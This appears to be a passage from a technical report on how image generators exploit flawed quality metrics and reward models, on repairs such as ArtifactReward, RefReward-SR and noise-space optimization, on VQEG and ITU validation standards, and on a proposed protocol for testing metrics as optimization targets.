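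To find out why the rewards did not prevent this, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of generated images, each with one clean image and one that people had marked as having artifacts. They counted how often each reward scored the clean image higher, with ties counting half. The rate was 53% for HPS, 56% for ORM, 58% for the object detector and 68% for ImageReward, another preference model. The margin of error is about seven percentage points, so HPS did no better than guessing.

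MANIQA, which had the smallest average gain in the robustness benchmark, scored the clean image higher in only 40% of pairs, significantly worse than guessing. A metric can be hard to manipulate with small pixel changes and still give a high score to an image of a person with three arms.

Hong and colleagues' remedy is an extra reward called ArtifactReward. It shows the image to an existing language model with vision and asks whether there are any unrealistic artifacts. The reward is the probability of a "no", relative to the two possible answers:

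$$R=\frac{p_{\text{no}}}{p_{\text{yes}}+p_{\text{no}}}.$$

The language model's weights stay fixed, and only the wording of the question changes. An automatic procedure revises the question using images that the model misjudges with the current wording, and keeps the versions that best separate clean from faulty images. About 200 labelled images are enough. The resulting question lists irregular lighting, misplaced objects and blending errors, and includes an instruction to ignore deliberate artistic effects. ArtifactReward scored the clean image higher in 80% of the pairs, though it had an advantage because it was tuned on examples of this kind.

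The next table shows how GPT-4o, OpenAI's multimodal model, judged the realism of the results on a public set of prompts. The small version of Janus-Pro has 1 billion parameters and the large one 7 billion. The last row is a published method that combines HPS, the object detector, ORM and a question-answering model.

| Training reward | Small model | Small, with ArtifactReward | Large model | Large, with ArtifactReward |
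|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.355 | – | 0.547 | – |
| HPS | 0.452 | 0.576 | 0.475 | 0.661 |
| Object detector | 0.410 | 0.555 | 0.517 | 0.630 |
| ORM | 0.475 | 0.560 | 0.580 | 0.636 |
| HPS and object detector | 0.481 | 0.577 | 0.570 | 0.647 |
| Four rewards | 0.495 | 0.558 | 0.593 | 0.645 |

These figures complicate the account of reward hacking. For the small model, every reward improved realism, even without ArtifactReward, so training probably failed to remove some of the artifacts rather than causing them. For the large model, HPS lowered realism from 0.547 to 0.475 while raising GPT-4o's aesthetic rating from 0.553 to 0.653. One explanation, as with VIF, is that a stronger generator has fewer real improvements left to make, so training raises the reward through exaggeration, in this case of colour. Two model sizes are not enough to confirm this.

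The pair of rewards beat either one alone at both sizes, but going from two to four added little. Rewards with the same weakness can't correct one another, and none of the rewards in these combinations reliably detected structural errors.

Adding ArtifactReward improved realism in all ten cases, usually with some loss in the aesthetic rating. But GPT-4o made these judgments, and two other language models got mostly similar results on a second benchmark. People labelled the artifact pairs but did not rate the trained generators. ArtifactReward also gave the faulty image the higher score in 39 of the 202 pairs, so it makes many errors that longer training could exploit.

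### An Inception Score of 660

Scores for whole sets of images can fail in the same way. Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, deliberately over-optimized the Inception Score, which rewards varied and recognizable images, and FID, which measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones. Both scores rely on the Inception classifier.

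They took a generator with an Inception Score of 255 and an FID of 3.31 and trained it at 100 times their usual learning rate. Its Inception Score rose to 660, while real photographs held back for testing scored 232. Its FID improved to 2.09, but its pictures had unnatural colours and clear artifacts.

A broader measure showed the damage. Yang and colleagues compute the same distance with six different networks, divide each result by the distance for held-back real photographs, and average the six ratios, so real photographs score exactly 1. The generator's score rose from 13.7 to 50.7, which means its images had moved much further from real photographs by this measure.

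This stress test used an extreme setting. At the normal learning rate, training on FID made the pictures look better, but the generator with the best FID did not produce the best-looking ones. Yang and colleagues preferred generators trained on newer networks, though some of those generators had an FID above 6.

Their remedy is to train on three networks at once. CLIP provides a fair check because they kept it out of the training. Its ratio improved from 23.3 for the original generator to 21.1 after training on Inception alone and to 9.8 after training on all three.

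They also collected 2,929 votes from 17 people, who preferred images from the generators trained on three networks to those from the original generators, but still preferred real photographs to the best generator's images. The voters did not compare generators trained on three networks with generators trained on one, so the evidence for using several networks comes from the CLIP ratio, other automatic scores and the researchers' own impressions.

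### Changing the training instead of the reward

Other repairs keep the flawed reward and try to limit the damage. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026) surveys several. GARDO penalizes images for which the reward model's uncertainty is high, since these are probably unlike anything in its training data. This works only if the uncertainty estimate is reliable, and the estimate can be low even when the model scores an unfamiliar image wrongly. GRPO-Guard repairs the clipping rule that limits each update, because the rule stops working properly as training proceeds.

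DDRL penalizes the generator for drifting away from real data, using the KL divergence from the data to the generator. This makes the generator less likely to stop producing kinds of picture that occur in the data. Like the KL penalty that Kwa and colleagues analysed, it is much weaker against occasional bad outputs. Suppose a generator matches the data perfectly and then replaces a random 1% of its pictures with bad ones that score highly. The penalty rises by at most −log 0.99, or about 0.01. (This is a worked example, not a published result.) If the reward for those pictures is large enough, it outweighs the penalty.

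### Letting the reward see the input

Reward models for super-resolution can also use the input image. A no-reference metric can't detect that a face has changed identity, because it isn't given the blurry input face for comparison. *RefReward-SR* (Song, Quan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a reward model that takes both the small input image and the enlarged one. Annotators ranked four candidate enlargements of each input by how well they matched it and how plausible the objects in them looked. The researchers trained a vision-language model on 4,699 of these groups, each ranked by at least three people.

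On 200 test groups, the new reward agreed with human annotators about 85% of the time, which is about as often as the annotators agreed with one another. MUSIQ agreed with them 61% of the time, CLIP-IQA 54% and LPIPS 62.5%. When half the candidates came from two super-resolution models not used in its training, the reward's agreement was 80%, compared with 82% among annotators. MUSIQ reached 74.5% in the earlier comparison of super-resolved pairs. It probably did worse here because these annotators judged faithfulness to the input as well as appearance.

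Song and colleagues then used it to train a super-resolution model, together with LPIPS and DeQA, a learned no-reference metric. To avoid the circularity of scoring the result with their own reward, they asked 15 people to compare outputs on 20 images. The trained model won 72.7% of its comparisons with the other models in the study, against 60.2% for the model they had started from. Much of the evidence for other repairs lacks this kind of human judgment of the optimized images. But 20 images is a small sample, and the participants followed the same criteria as the annotators whose rankings had trained the reward. The study therefore confirms that training achieved its goal, but it did not test whether viewers with other priorities would agree.

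Song and colleagues also repeated the training with parts of the reward removed. With RefReward-SR removed, leaving LPIPS and DeQA, five of six held-out no-reference metrics were higher than with the complete reward. MUSIQ, for example, rose from 71.7 to 73.5. But they report twisted structures and objects whose meaning had changed. Removing LPIPS instead raised all six metrics, although the invented detail strayed further from the input.

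No panel rated these partial versions, so we have only the researchers' description of the damage. If it is right, held-out metrics are less useful as a check. In the CLIP-IQA experiment they fell, and their fall was a sign of the problem. Here nearly all of them rose, because they are also no-reference metrics and can't compare the output with the input.

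## When optimizing a quality score does improve images

In several experiments, people preferred images that an optimizer had changed to raise a quality score. Some of these optimizers followed the gradient of a metric that is easy to fool. In each case, something besides the score limited how the optimizer could change the image.

### Choosing one setting of a denoiser

The smallest search was in the denoising experiment from the section on naturalness, where Mittal and colleagues used a regression on BRISQUE's features to choose BM3D's noise setting. This gave significantly higher MS-SSIM than BM3D's default setting at nine of the ten noise levels tested, and no significant difference at the tenth. They note that their method resembles an earlier one by Zhu and Milanfar, who chose denoiser settings with a no-reference measure of image content.

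The regression could only change how strongly BM3D smoothed a picture. At worst, the result was too blurry or too grainy, and MS-SSIM penalizes both. But a small search space is safe only if none of its options exploits the metric, and De Oliveira and colleagues were able to exploit PESQ by changing only one sample of each recording.

### Searching a diffusion model's noise

Zhang, Li and colleagues gave the optimizer far more freedom. They started from a flawed photograph x₀ and looked for an image x that minimizes

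$$D(x,x_0)-\lambda\,q(x),$$

where q is the score from a no-reference metric, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and λ is its weight. D measures how far the image has strayed from the photograph. To compute it, they shrank both images by a factor of 32 in each direction and took the distance between the results. A photograph of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a thumbnail of 16 by 16, so D preserves the overall colours and layout but leaves the optimizer free to invent detail.

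Optimizing the score by adjusting raw pixels did not visibly improve the images. At the best value of λ, the changes raised the score but were too faint to see, and at higher values the distortion became increasingly obvious. Pixels can change independently, so the optimizer can create patterns that no photograph contains and that were absent from the metric's training data.

They then searched over the noise z from which a diffusion model, Stable Diffusion, builds its picture:

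$$z^\star=\arg\min_z\; D\big(h(z),x_0\big)-\lambda\,q\big(h(z)\big).$$

Here h is the denoising process, which takes 20 steps. The noise that corresponds to the starting photograph came from running this process backwards with EDICT, a method that keeps two linked copies of the image so that every step can be reversed exactly. An added network called ControlNet gave the generator the flawed photograph as a guide. The optimizer adjusted z for at most 40 steps, and the weights of all the networks stayed fixed.

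A change to the noise z affects the picture only through a network that has learned to turn noise into photographs, so it tends to appear as fur, foliage or a crisper edge rather than a grid of coloured pixels. Bad pictures are still possible, because EDICT is reversible and so some noise exists for every picture that Stable Diffusion's compressed format can represent. But the optimizer probably finds better pictures first, and 40 steps leave it little time to reach the bad ones.

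Because EDICT is reversible, the process returns almost the same photograph unless someone changes the noise. The metric has to guide that change, and the generator determines how it affects the picture.

The two other safeguards also mattered, judging by the researchers' inspection of examples. The generator produced invented, over-smoothed and cartoon-like content without ControlNet. Without the distance term, the pictures still improved, but their colours drifted from the photograph's.

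### Eight metrics as guides

Zhang and colleagues ran this procedure with eight metrics on 500 photographs with real camera flaws. For each of the 28 pairs of metrics, they selected 20 photographs for which the two results looked very different. Twenty-five people then made all 560 comparisons, choosing the higher-quality picture each time. The table shows the resulting scores. A lead of one point means viewers would prefer that metric's picture 75% of the time. The middle column gives each metric's rank correlation with human ratings on SPAQ, a database of smartphone photographs.

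| Metric | Correlation with ratings | Score as a guide |
|---|---|---|
| LIQE | 0.881 | 1.220 |
| MUSIQ | 0.853 | 1.088 |
| UNIQUE | 0.838 | 0.870 |
| HyperIQA | 0.776 | 0.433 |
| DBCNN | 0.789 | 0.294 |
| CLIPIQA+ | 0.855 | −0.812 |
| PaQ-2-PiQ | 0.827 | −0.886 |
| NIQE | 0.706 | −2.218 |

A good generator doesn't make up for a poor metric. NIQE, the only hand-built metric, came last. Its score implies that viewers would prefer the picture guided by PaQ-2-PiQ, the next worst, to the one guided by NIQE about 82% of the time, and the one guided by LIQE about 99% of the time.

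This experiment is closer to a human test of NIQE as an optimization target than those in earlier sections, but it compares the metrics only with one another. So NIQE's last place doesn't prove that optimizing for it made the photographs worse, although the researchers show one good photograph that it distorted. They also used the same settings for every metric, and NIQE might have done better with settings chosen for it.

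CLIPIQA+, a version of CLIP-IQA with learned prompts, had the second-highest correlation with ratings but ranked sixth as a guide. Its correlation was almost identical to MUSIQ's, yet the scores imply that viewers would choose the image guided by MUSIQ 90% of the time. In the examples shown, CLIPIQA+ changed the images very little, so its low rank may be due to flaws it left in place rather than new ones it added.

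The two rankings have a correlation of 0.62, though with only eight metrics this could be chance. Zhang and colleagues suggest that metrics with similar accuracy may rely on different shortcuts in their training data, and that these shortcuts become apparent only when someone optimizes the metrics.

The results led to a better metric, MS-LIQE, which combines LIQE's network with MUSIQ's practice of processing an image at several sizes. Viewers preferred images guided by MS-LIQE to those guided by LIQE 76.4% of the time.

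The strongest evidence of real improvement comes from a further test that used MS-LIQE to refine the output of existing restoration systems. Scores on three metrics that the optimizer had not used, MANIQA, Q-Align and VisualQuality-R1, rose in all 16 combinations of system and test set. For each test set, people compared the strongest system's output with the refined version. They preferred the refined version 85.6% and 79.6% of the time on two super-resolution sets, 88.0% on faces and 76.8% on low-light photographs.

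Each of these figures comes from ten pictures, again chosen because the two versions differed most, so the preference on a typical picture may be weaker. People also judged quality, not accuracy. A 16-by-16 thumbnail can't show a changed eyelid or a misspelled sign, which matters if the picture is evidence or a medical scan.

### Training super-resolution on MUSIQ

Zhang, Rangrej and colleagues trained the generator itself on HGGT, the dataset of original photographs and enhanced versions introduced earlier. The established method uses as targets only the enhanced versions that annotators judged better than the original. Zhang and colleagues instead cropped the same area from the original and its four enhanced versions at each training step, and used the crop with the highest MUSIQ score as the target.

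This is selection applied to the training data. The network learns from pictures that already exist, so it never receives a target that someone has optimized to deceive MUSIQ. In a second stage, they added MUSIQ to the loss:

$$\tilde L=L-\lambda_Q\,Q(\hat I),\qquad \lambda_Q=0.05,$$

where Î is the network's output, Q is its MUSIQ score, and L still includes pixel error and a comparison of neural-network features with the target. This stage was short, at 20,000 steps compared with 300,000 for the main training, and it changed only the small low-rank addition to the weights that the first section described.

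The table shows the results for SwinIR on 100 test images. NIMA, Q-Align and TOPIQ are learned metrics that played no part in training.

| Training | MUSIQ | NIMA | Q-Align | TOPIQ | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets approved by annotators | 66.4 | 5.16 | 3.56 | 0.62 | 22.30 |
| Targets chosen by MUSIQ | 68.1 | 5.21 | 3.67 | 0.66 | 22.08 |
| Targets chosen by MUSIQ, then MUSIQ in the loss | 70.8 | 5.29 | 3.75 | 0.70 | 21.77 |

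All three held-out metrics rose at both stages, but Song and colleagues' experiment showed that such metrics can rise while structures become twisted, so human judgments are more informative. Zhang and colleagues asked 12 volunteers to compare the final network with the one trained on annotators' choices. The volunteers preferred the final network 69.7% of the time on average, with a 95% interval of 60% to 79%. The study tested both uses of MUSIQ together, so it doesn't show whether the loss added any visible improvement.

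They also replaced MUSIQ in the loss with a more heavily weighted discriminator, but NIMA and Q-Align scores did not improve. They suggest this is because discriminators are not trained to match human ratings.

PaQ-2-PiQ did little better as a replacement. Adding it to the loss of a SwinIR trained on annotators' choices raised the Q-Align score only from 3.56 to 3.58, while adding MUSIQ raised it to 3.70. PaQ-2-PiQ had agreed with people most often in the first test of super-resolved pairs, but it worked poorly both here and in the diffusion experiment, whereas MUSIQ worked well in both.

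Liu and colleagues, by contrast, saw held-out metrics fall when they tuned diffusion models on CLIP-IQA. The two studies used different metrics, generators and constraints, so we can't tell which difference mattered. Even with the constraints, some problems remained. Zhang and colleagues show mangled text and lines that run in the wrong direction, and they observe that people might prefer blurred letters to wrong ones.

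### Asking for a quality level

A generator can also learn what high-scoring images look like without being trained to maximize the score. In *IQA-Adapter*, Abud, Lavrushkin and colleagues (2025) scored about three million captioned images with existing quality and aesthetic models. They then trained a small addition to the text-to-image model SDXL to reconstruct each image given its caption and score. When generating an image, the user asks for a score at the 99th percentile of the training images.

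The metric never scores the generator's output during training, and no gradient passes through it. A strange image that would score far above every photograph has no influence unless it is in the training set. If the generator learned its task perfectly, asking for the top 1% of scores would make any given image at most 100 times as likely as in the training data. Best-of-n selection has a similar limit. In practice, the limit is only approximate because SDXL exaggerates the difference between a requested condition and its absence. Abud and colleagues warn that too strong a setting makes pictures look over-stylized.

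Zhang, Li and colleagues compared changing only the starting noise with a more direct method, which adds the metric's gradient at each denoising step. The direct method raised the score it optimized but generally failed to raise others, even though a pretrained diffusion model produced the images. When only the starting noise changes, the whole denoising process can turn each change into something natural. A gradient added late in the process leaves few steps for that, which may explain the different results.

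Most versions of IQA-Adapter, including those trained on a single metric, raised scores by an average of 7% to 9% across many metrics. Scores on the training metric did not rise much more than the rest, whereas exploiting a metric usually raises its score far more than others.

Human raters also preferred images from SDXL with an adapter set to high quality. In a study with 1,017 participants and 300 prompts, at least ten people judged each pair of images. The high-quality setting won a majority of votes on 60% of pairs, and plain SDXL won 32%. Extra training can't fully explain this, because the same adapter won less often when set to medium quality and least often when set to low quality.

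Some adapters followed prompts less accurately. On GenEval, a benchmark that uses an object detector to check whether a picture matches its prompt, plain SDXL got 43.8% of the counting prompts right, while the adapter trained on MANIQA got only 36.6%. Abud and colleagues think this happens because some adapters add small details, which can include extra objects.

The method needs only scores, so it would also work with a hand-built metric such as BRISQUE. But the generator would then imitate the photographs BRISQUE rates highly, and BRISQUE's scores have a correlation of only about 0.6 with human ratings of ordinary mobile photographs.

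### Reinforcement learning tied to the original

Xu and colleagues, whose reinforcement learning method the first section introduced, kept ordinary training on clean originals alongside the quality reward. They set the balance separately for each image in a batch, using the weight

$$w_i=\frac{\lVert y_i-g_i\rVert}{\max_j\lVert y_j-g_j\rVert},$$

where y is the model's output and g the clean original. The quality reward has weight w and ordinary training has weight 1 − w. The reward therefore dominates for images that the model restores badly, and loses influence as the output gets closer to the original.

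The next table shows results for one model, DiffBIR, on real low-light photographs. Higher PSNR and lower LPIPS and FID are better. Xu and colleagues chose DeQA-Score, a learned quality model, as their main reward.

| Training | PSNR | LPIPS | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 16.89 | 0.114 | 88.6 |
| More ordinary training, focused on hard images | 17.35 | 0.099 | 80.7 |
| Distance to the original as reward | 18.54 | 0.119 | 81.2 |
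| CLIP-IQA as reward | 21.51 | 0.092 | 70.8 |
| DeQA-Score as reward, without the weights w | 20.89 | 0.094 | 70.7 |
| DeQA-Score as reward, with the weights | 22.11 | 0.085 | 64.6 |
| The same, after updating the reward model | 23.37 | 0.081 | 61.9 |

The full method beat additional ordinary training on every measure in all 22 combinations of restoration model and low-light test set (eight models on two sets, and three of those models on two more). The comparison is fair because both versions were trained for the same number of additional steps. PSNR and LPIPS are full-reference metrics, so invented detail that only raises a quality model's score should not improve them.

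DiffBIR's gain of 4.8 decibels over additional ordinary training is unusually large, since the other seven models gained between 0.6 and 1.0 decibels on the same photographs. In low-light photography, PSNR depends heavily on overall brightness, so part of DiffBIR's gain may come from getting the exposure right.

For the last row, the researchers collected new quality labels for the generator's outputs, retrained the reward model on them and ran reinforcement learning again. By then the reward model had been trained on the kind of image it was scoring, which may not be true of a fixed metric. The further gain suggests that retraining the reward model helped, though the generator also received more training in the second round.

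Xu and colleagues present good evidence that a quality reward can bring restored images closer to the originals, but they did not run a study with viewers to measure how much of the improvement people would notice.

### Learning which noise to start from

The noise search by Zhang, Li and colleagues has to start again for every photograph. Two studies from late 2026 train a second network to choose good starting noise for generators that need only one or a few steps. The generator's weights stay fixed. Shin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models*, define the ideal distribution of noise as

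$$q^\star(z)\propto q_0(z)\,\exp\left(\frac{r(g(z))}{\alpha}\right),$$

where q₀ is the usual random noise, g is the generator, r is the reward and α sets how strongly to stay close to normal behaviour. They prove that passing this noise through the generator gives exactly the distribution that solves the KL-penalized problem from the first section. In theory, then, choosing the noise offers no more protection than retraining the generator with the same penalty. If the reward greatly overrates certain images that the generator can produce, both methods will favour those images.

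Shin and colleagues trained image generators on two rewards, a learned aesthetic score and the compressibility of the image as a JPEG file. Compressibility is a simple formula that isn't meant to measure quality, and a blank picture would score extremely well on it. With four-step generation, reinforcement learning on the generator's weights raised both rewards, but ImageReward scores and image diversity fell substantially. Choosing the noise also raised the rewards, and it preserved ImageReward scores and diversity much better. Shin and colleagues suspect that changing the weights of such a generator makes it lose what it learned in its original training.

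In *Learning Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Few-Step Generative Models*, Kim, Kim and Ye (2026) train a network, LeNO, to make a small correction to each random starting noise. They rescale the corrected noise to its original length, so only its direction changes, and they penalize large corrections. They prove that this penalty also limits how far the noise distribution can drift, measured by KL divergence.

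LeNO was trained for SDXL-Turbo, a one-step generator, separately on each of three learned rewards. The table compares LeNO with generating 800 images and keeping the best.

| Reward | No optimization | LeNO | Best of 800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic score | 5.34 | 5.46 | 5.71 |
| PickScore | 21.93 | 22.72 | 22.99 |
| ImageReward | 0.76 | 1.02 | 1.20 |

Kim and colleagues also measured other rewards, held-out quality metrics and how much images for the same prompt varied, and found no evident reward hacking. In a separate experiment, they trained LeNO on four rewards at once for another generator, SANA-Sprint. SANA-Sprint's score on GenEval, which they had not used in training, rose from 0.67 to 0.70.

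LeNO raised each reward less than best-of-800 did, and by the formula in the first section, best-of-800 can shift the distribution of outputs by a KL divergence of only 5.7. LeNO is faster because it needs one correction instead of 800 attempts. The absence of reward hacking is encouraging, but the optimization was fairly mild, so this is little evidence of what would happen at much higher rewards.

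GenEval is also not a very independent check, because some of the four rewards already measure how well a picture matches its prompt. It detects missing objects, but not bent limbs or false texture. Both studies used automatic scores for their main image results, so the evidence for these methods is weaker than the evidence from human preferences for IQA-Adapter or the refined restorations.

### Rewarding a whole set of images

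The rewards covered so far in this section score one picture at a time, but a distribution-wise reward scores a whole set, for example by its Fréchet distance from real photographs. If a generator gives every portrait the same exaggerated skin texture, each portrait may score well on its own, but the average features of the set move away from those of real portraits. The reward should fall if the network computing the features responds to skin texture.

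Yang and colleagues' results support this approach, since viewers preferred the generators trained on such distances to the originals. But their Inception Score of 660 shows that scoring a set of images isn't enough by itself. The Inception Score doesn't compare the set with real photographs, so it need not fall when the pictures stop looking real.

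## What tests an optimization-grade metric should pass

A metric is optimization-grade if its gains still track human judgment after a system has optimized it. Standards bodies wrote the main rules for evaluating quality metrics with measurement in mind, so a metric can satisfy them and still be easy to exploit. Vision researchers have developed methods that come closer to what is needed, because they search for a metric's errors instead of relying on a test set to reveal them.

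### What the standards require

The Video Quality Experts Group's *Evaluation of new methods for objective testing of video quality* (1998) describes a planned contest between full-reference video metrics. Entrants had to submit working software by early August and received the test videos only in late September. An independent committee chose the videos, and independent laboratories recomputed about a fifth of the scores. The group planned to judge each metric by its linear and rank correlations with viewers' ratings and by its share of outliers, videos where its error exceeded twice the standard error of the rating.

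These rules stopped entrants from fitting their metrics to the test videos. Optimization creates the opposite problem, because the images are fitted to the metric.

VQEG relied on varied test scenes, recommending at least 20, and had no separate measure of how well a metric generalizes. Its plan also had Tektronix correct any overall change in brightness, contrast or colour before viewers and metrics judged the videos, so a metric that rewards extra contrast, as VMAF later did, could have passed the test with that flaw undetected.

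ITU's *Methodological framework for specifying accuracy and cross-calibration of video quality metrics* (2004) defines a metric's resolving power as the score difference above which viewers' average ratings also differ reliably. It also distinguishes three errors a metric can make when comparing two videos. In a false tie, viewers see a difference but the scores are the same. In a false differentiation, the scores differ but viewers see no difference. In a false ranking, which ITU generally considers the worst error, the video that viewers like less gets the better score.

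Resolving power is an average over the whole quality scale, because typical datasets are too small to calculate it separately for good and bad videos. If a generator's outputs are all near the top of the scale, the average can be misleading.

The same document asks developers to publish tables showing where their metric has proved accurate, where it has not, and where nobody has tested it. In the sample tables, a metric passes for video at 3 megabits per second but fails at the same bitrate when the transmission contains errors. ITU treats the accuracy figures as a reasonable estimate only for uses similar to those in the test data.

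The current general standard is ITU's P.1401, *Methods, metrics and procedures for statistical evaluation, qualification and comparison* (2020), which ITU describes as a framework for any type of media. It covers prediction error, outliers, linear correlation, worst cases and tests of whether two metrics differ significantly. None of its section headings concerns images or sounds optimized to score well.

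PESQ's official title limits it to narrow-band telephone networks and speech codecs, which are programs that compress speech. De Oliveira and colleagues point out that its developers did not design it to evaluate neural networks that remove noise from recordings. According to the status page for *Perceptual evaluation of speech quality (PESQ)* (2001), ITU deleted the standard on 5 January 2024 and refers users to P.863, the standard for POLQA. ITU lists uses of P.863 that it does not intend, that need more investigation or that nobody has validated, and says the algorithm can't replace subjective testing.

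More recent metrics have been tested much more thoroughly. SIGMM Records' *VQEG Column* reports that developing the P.1204 family of video metrics involved 26 viewing tests with at least 24 people each. The developers kept half the tests for validation. Accuracy still depended heavily on the material. One metric in the family, which predicts quality from only the codec, bit rate, frame rate and resolution, had a linear correlation with ratings of 0.92 on one collection of video-game footage and 0.59 on another.

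The standards also don't specify what counts as a pass. Pinson (2025), in *New Statistical Methods*, reports that the question "How good is good enough?" arises whenever ITU discusses adopting a metric, and that it can't be answered with correlation, prediction error and outlier ratio. In practice, experts compare new metrics with PSNR, although they agree that it is hard to justify as a baseline. Pinson suggests comparing a metric with a given number of people instead. For example, a no-reference metric might be good enough if its error rate matches one person's.

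The error rate alone is not enough to judge a metric as an optimization target, because a fixed metric repeats the same error at every training step, whereas a picture misjudged by one viewer may be judged correctly by the next.

Standards for generated images are at an early stage. *Quality Prediction of AI Generated Images and Videos*, a 2024 survey, points out that most existing quality models measure fidelity to a clean reference and were not designed with generative artifacts in mind. VQEG's *Subjective and objective assessment of GenAI content (SOGAI)* describes a working group that aims to standardize both viewing tests and metrics for generated content. In September 2026, China submitted a document on viewing tests to ITU, *Study on Subjective Quality Assessment Methods for AI-Generated Video*.

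### Methods that search for errors

*Maximum differentiation (MAD) competition* (Wang and Simoncelli, 2008) proposes having a computer construct the images on which two metrics disagree most. The computer holds the first metric's score fixed while changing an image to make the second metric's score as high as possible, and then as low as possible. The two resulting images have the same score on the first metric, so if viewers see an obvious difference in quality, that metric is wrong. The metrics then swap roles.

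Their simplest example concerns the contrast between a bright square and a darker background. One model defines contrast as the difference in brightness, while another divides that difference by the brightness of the background. Suppose a square of brightness 20 lies on a background of 10, and a square of 200 lies on a background of 190. The difference is 10 in both cases, but the ratio is 1 in the first and about 0.05 in the second. If viewers find the first square much more conspicuous, the difference model fails. (These brightness values are a worked example.)

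Wang and Simoncelli then compared SSIM with mean squared error, on which PSNR is based. They added ten levels of noise to each of ten photographs. They used each noisy picture to make one pair of images with equal squared error but very different SSIM, and another with equal SSIM but very different squared error. Five people each judged all 200 pairs twice. At low noise levels, they could only guess which image was better, but at medium and high levels, they could tell apart the images with equal squared error much more easily than those with equal SSIM, which favours SSIM.

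If viewers see a clear difference, the fixed metric is wrong. Seeing no difference is inconclusive, because the search may have got stuck before it reached the worst images. Wang and Simoncelli therefore present the method as a way to falsify one metric, not to fully validate the other.

MAD needs gradients, compares only two metrics and can produce very unnatural images. Ma, Duanmu and colleagues (2020), in *Group Maximum Differentiation Competition*, avoid these problems by selecting from existing images. (Kede Ma led this work; the super-resolution metric called Ma is by Chao Ma.) Their method, gMAD, has four steps:

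1. Compute every metric's score for every image in a large collection that nobody has rated.
2. Choose one metric as the "defender" and group the images that have nearly the same defender score.
3. Within each group, find the images with the highest and lowest scores on each of the other metrics, the "attackers".
4. Ask people to compare the two images in each pair, then repeat with the next defender.

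The number of pairs that people have to judge depends on the number of metrics, not on the size of the image collection. With 16 metrics and one pair for each combination of attacker and defender, they have to judge 240 pairs.

Ma and colleagues give each metric two scores. Aggressiveness measures how well it exposes errors in other metrics, and resistance measures how well it holds up when other metrics are used to look for its errors. A metric that is accurate on most images but wrong on a few unusual ones can have high aggressiveness and low resistance, and it would be risky to optimize.

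A developer can run gMAD on a collection of the generator's own outputs, but the method only finds errors on images in that collection. A generator trained on the metric may start making images unlike any it made before.

Berardino, Ballé and colleagues (2017), in *Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations*, search instead for small changes to a single image. A model converts the image x into a list of features f(x). How strongly the features respond to a small change depends on the matrix

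$$J=\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right)^{\top}\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}.$$

Each eigenvector of J is a pattern of pixel changes, and its eigenvalue λ measures how strongly that pattern affects the features. The model predicts that the pattern becomes visible at a strength proportional to 1/√λ. The patterns with the largest and smallest eigenvalues, called eigen-distortions, should therefore be the easiest and hardest to see. Experimenters add each of these two patterns to the photograph at various strengths to find its threshold, the strength at which viewers identify the altered picture 75% of the time. The further apart the two thresholds are, the better the model matches human vision.

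Berardino and colleagues trained several models to predict the ratings in TID2008. On held-out images, the linear correlation with the ratings was 0.86 for a neural network with 436,908 parameters, 0.84 for a model built on an object-recognition network, and 0.82 for a 12-parameter model of early human vision. They then measured how well 19 people could see each model's eigen-distortions, the changes it predicts to be most and least visible, on six photographs. The early-vision model predicted human sensitivity significantly better than the other two, despite having the lowest correlation with the ratings.

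*Discriminating image representations with principal distortions*, a 2024 extension of this work, points out that the method can't distinguish two models whose extreme patterns are similar, because it ignores the patterns in between. The method also suits hand-built metrics poorly. BRISQUE, for example, has far fewer features than an image has pixels, so a huge number of independent patterns have an eigenvalue of zero, and no single pattern is the hardest for the metric to detect. A tester could still search among those patterns for the ones that viewers find most objectionable.

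MAD, gMAD and eigen-distortions test a metric without training a generator on it. The diffusion experiment by Zhang and colleagues came closer to actual use, because people compared the images produced by optimizing each metric.

### A proposed protocol

The protocol below is this report's own proposal, and nobody has tried it as a whole. It begins with a written statement of use that names the generator, the kind of images, the optimizer, what the optimizer may change and how far the score may rise. The statement must also define what viewers will judge, because a restored face can look excellent but belong to the wrong person.

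First, people compare pairs of outputs that the generator made from the same input before any optimization. The metric should agree with the majority on pairs of similar quality as well as on easy ones. This test would have raised doubts about NIQE for super-resolution, where it did little better than guessing. It would have ruled out MANIQA as a check on structural errors in text-to-image models, where it did worse than guessing. Some pairs should come from a gMAD search, which finds outputs on which the metric disagrees most with other metrics. If the outputs must be faithful to the input, viewers need to see the input too.

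Testers then alter a sample of outputs in known ways and compare the change in score with viewers' preferences. The table lists alterations that have exposed errors in existing metrics.

| Alteration | Error to look for | Where it has occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Score improves | Laplacian variance |
| Halos from sharpening | Score improves although viewers object | Laplacian variance, VMAF |
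| Stronger contrast | Score keeps improving after viewers begin to object | VMAF |
| Faded contrast or wrong saturation | Score hardly changes | BRISQUE, NIQE |
| Smoothing of fine texture | Score improves | NIQE on video of grass |
| Invented texture | Score improves although viewers object | CLIP-IQA as a training loss |

An alteration can rightly raise the score, because viewers often like a little more contrast. Testers should therefore apply each alteration at several strengths and check that the score starts to fall roughly where viewers start to object. Scoring takes little compute, so testers can try many strengths and show viewers only the cases where the score doesn't get worse. Invented texture is the hardest alteration to prepare. Testers could paste regions from an over-optimized generator's outputs into clean images, much as Liu and colleagues did with super-resolved regions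 to train FinPercep-RM.

The most important test is a trial optimization. Developers train the generator on the metric as planned and train a control version for the same number of steps without it. They save both versions at several points, and viewers compare the outputs at each point. The control separates the metric's effect from that of extra training, which the MetricGAN result could not do. Several points are necessary because a metric may help at first and do harm later, as when text-to-image training on HPS began to collapse only after many steps.

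Developers should choose these points in advance. They commonly keep whichever version scores best on the metric, as de Oliveira and colleagues did with PESQ, but this favours the version that exploits the metric most.

A drop in held-out metrics can signal a problem between viewing tests. Held-out metrics fell when Liu and colleagues tuned super-resolution models on CLIP-IQA, and that drop would have been such a signal. For restoration, at least one held-out metric should compare the output with the input or the original. Rising scores can't replace viewers. In Song and colleagues' experiment, scores rose even though the images contained twisted structures.

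The trial also needs several random seeds, because one run may find a loophole that another misses. If each run has a 20% chance of finding a loophole, there is a 33% chance (0.8⁵) that five runs all miss it, and it takes 14 runs to bring that chance below 5%. Even if none of the five runs finds a loophole, the true failure rate could be as high as 45%, at the 95% confidence level.

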